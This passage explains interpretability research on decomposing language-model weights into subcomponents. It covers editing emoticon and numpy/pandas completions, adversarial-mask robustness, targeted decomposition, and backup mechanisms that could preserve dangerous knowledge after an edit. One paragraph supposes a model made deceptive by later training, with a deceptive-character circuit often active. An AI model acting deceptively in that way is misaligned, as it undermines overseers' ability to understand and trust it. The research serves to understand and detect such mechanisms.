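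If a subcomponent is a real part of the model's computation, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the colon instead of a bracket. Changing what the model predicts after every colon would not work, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

They found several subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active almost only on the first character of an emoticon. They chose one, left the direction it reads from unchanged, and replaced the direction it writes to with one that makes "o" more likely. The edit worked, but it had some side effects on other text.

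For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix, to produce "o" after the same characters while changing as little else as possible. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby tokens than the manual edit, but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both measures.

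The team also admits that it picked an easy case, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. But the edit needed no training examples and was the first technique the team tried. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, since the team used the chosen subcomponent to find examples to train them on. Manual editing might be more useful when training examples are hard to collect.

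### Robustness and missing explanations

VPD trains against harmful masks, but a longer search still finds very harmful ones. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing all the model's weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67, so by this measure the worst masks do more than half as much damage, even though they change only subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant.

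Some of this may be the harmless kind of failure, in which masks exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition must be before researchers can combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the model. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition is good enough if the harmful masks are unlike any change someone would make to study or edit the model. But they also think VPD could be much more robust, and they consider their search for harmful masks fairly primitive.

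The diagrams of how subcomponents affect one another are also incomplete. To draw a link, the team multiplies the first subcomponent's activation, its importance, and the gradient of the second subcomponent's activation with respect to the first. It blocks gradients that pass through other subcomponents, so the link shows only direct effects. Each link is a single number for one text, so it doesn't show how the effect would change on another text, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. Gradients can also be misleading in attention heads, as they were for APD.

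### Are transformers sparse enough?

The team announced VPD as more or less ready for use on models that people care about. One reader doubted this because the method looks for parts that matter on only a small share of tokens, while the reader expected the most important circuits to be useful on many. For example, a circuit for playing a deceptive character might rarely be active on ordinary training text but be active much of the time in a model that later training had made deceptive. The reader also thought that transformers didn't look very sparse, though a sparse explanation might still exist because the world they model probably has a sparse description.

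One of the authors replied that VPD can find parts that the model uses almost everywhere, such as the pair that directs attention to recent tokens. The author conceded that it would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used them all at every position. The author expected separating them to be much easier if each was sometimes inactive, unless they were always active together, but was unsure how well the current version would do this in practice.

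The pair for recent tokens shows that a part can be active nearly all the time and still be found. But this is an easier case than the one the reader described, because the second layer has only 15 query subcomponents in use and few of them are active that often. The model is also small, and nobody has used VPD to decompose a model with the kind of later training the reader had in mind.

### Decomposing only part of a model

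Scaling VPD to the largest language models would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) propose decomposing only the parts of a model that handle a chosen set of texts.

Running the usual method on just those texts doesn't work well because their activations cover only a small part of the activation space. The subcomponents can therefore behave in any way outside that part, and removing a subcomponent has unpredictable effects on other texts. Christensen and Smith's experiment with two sentences about athletes has this weakness because it used only the target data.

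Targeted decomposition trains on the chosen texts and on general text in parallel. It splits each weight matrix into a set of subcomponents and one large catch-all component that holds the rest of the original weights. On the chosen texts, adversarial masks can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. On general text, the catch-all always stays on. The importance penalty applies to subcomponents on both kinds of text, which pushes any mechanism the chosen texts don't need into the catch-all.

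Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested this on the compressed-computation network from APD. They chose three of its 100 inputs and recovered the three corresponding subcomponents in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full network.

They then took the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed and targeted CSS, the language for styling web pages. Using about 7% as much compute as the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made from these alone predicted CSS roughly as the original did, with a KL divergence from it of about 0.6. On English and every other programming language they tested, the divergence was at least 2, and in English the model tended to repeat the word "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

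The researchers tested editing on a larger model with 12 layers, similar in size to GPT-2 small. They targeted two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased its completion with almost no effect on other text. They also chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the directions that each pair writes to, which made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is good evidence that the subcomponents are real parts of the computation, because they weren't trained to be swapped and the researchers tried only these two pairs. They note, however, that short memorised phrases are much easier to edit than general knowledge.

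The choice of texts affects what the method finds. In the four-layer model, targeting the two Python lines gave 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition has 1,708 active on the same lines. One reason is that, as with APD, two mechanisms can merge if they are always active together on the chosen texts.

The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone, the importance penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with two attention layers that could each copy a number, and found that the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. They saw preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment, but not in the Python one. Methods that decompose the whole model, including VPD, haven't solved it either. The problem matters most when removing dangerous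 knowledge from a model, because a backup mechanism could keep that knowledge available after the edit.
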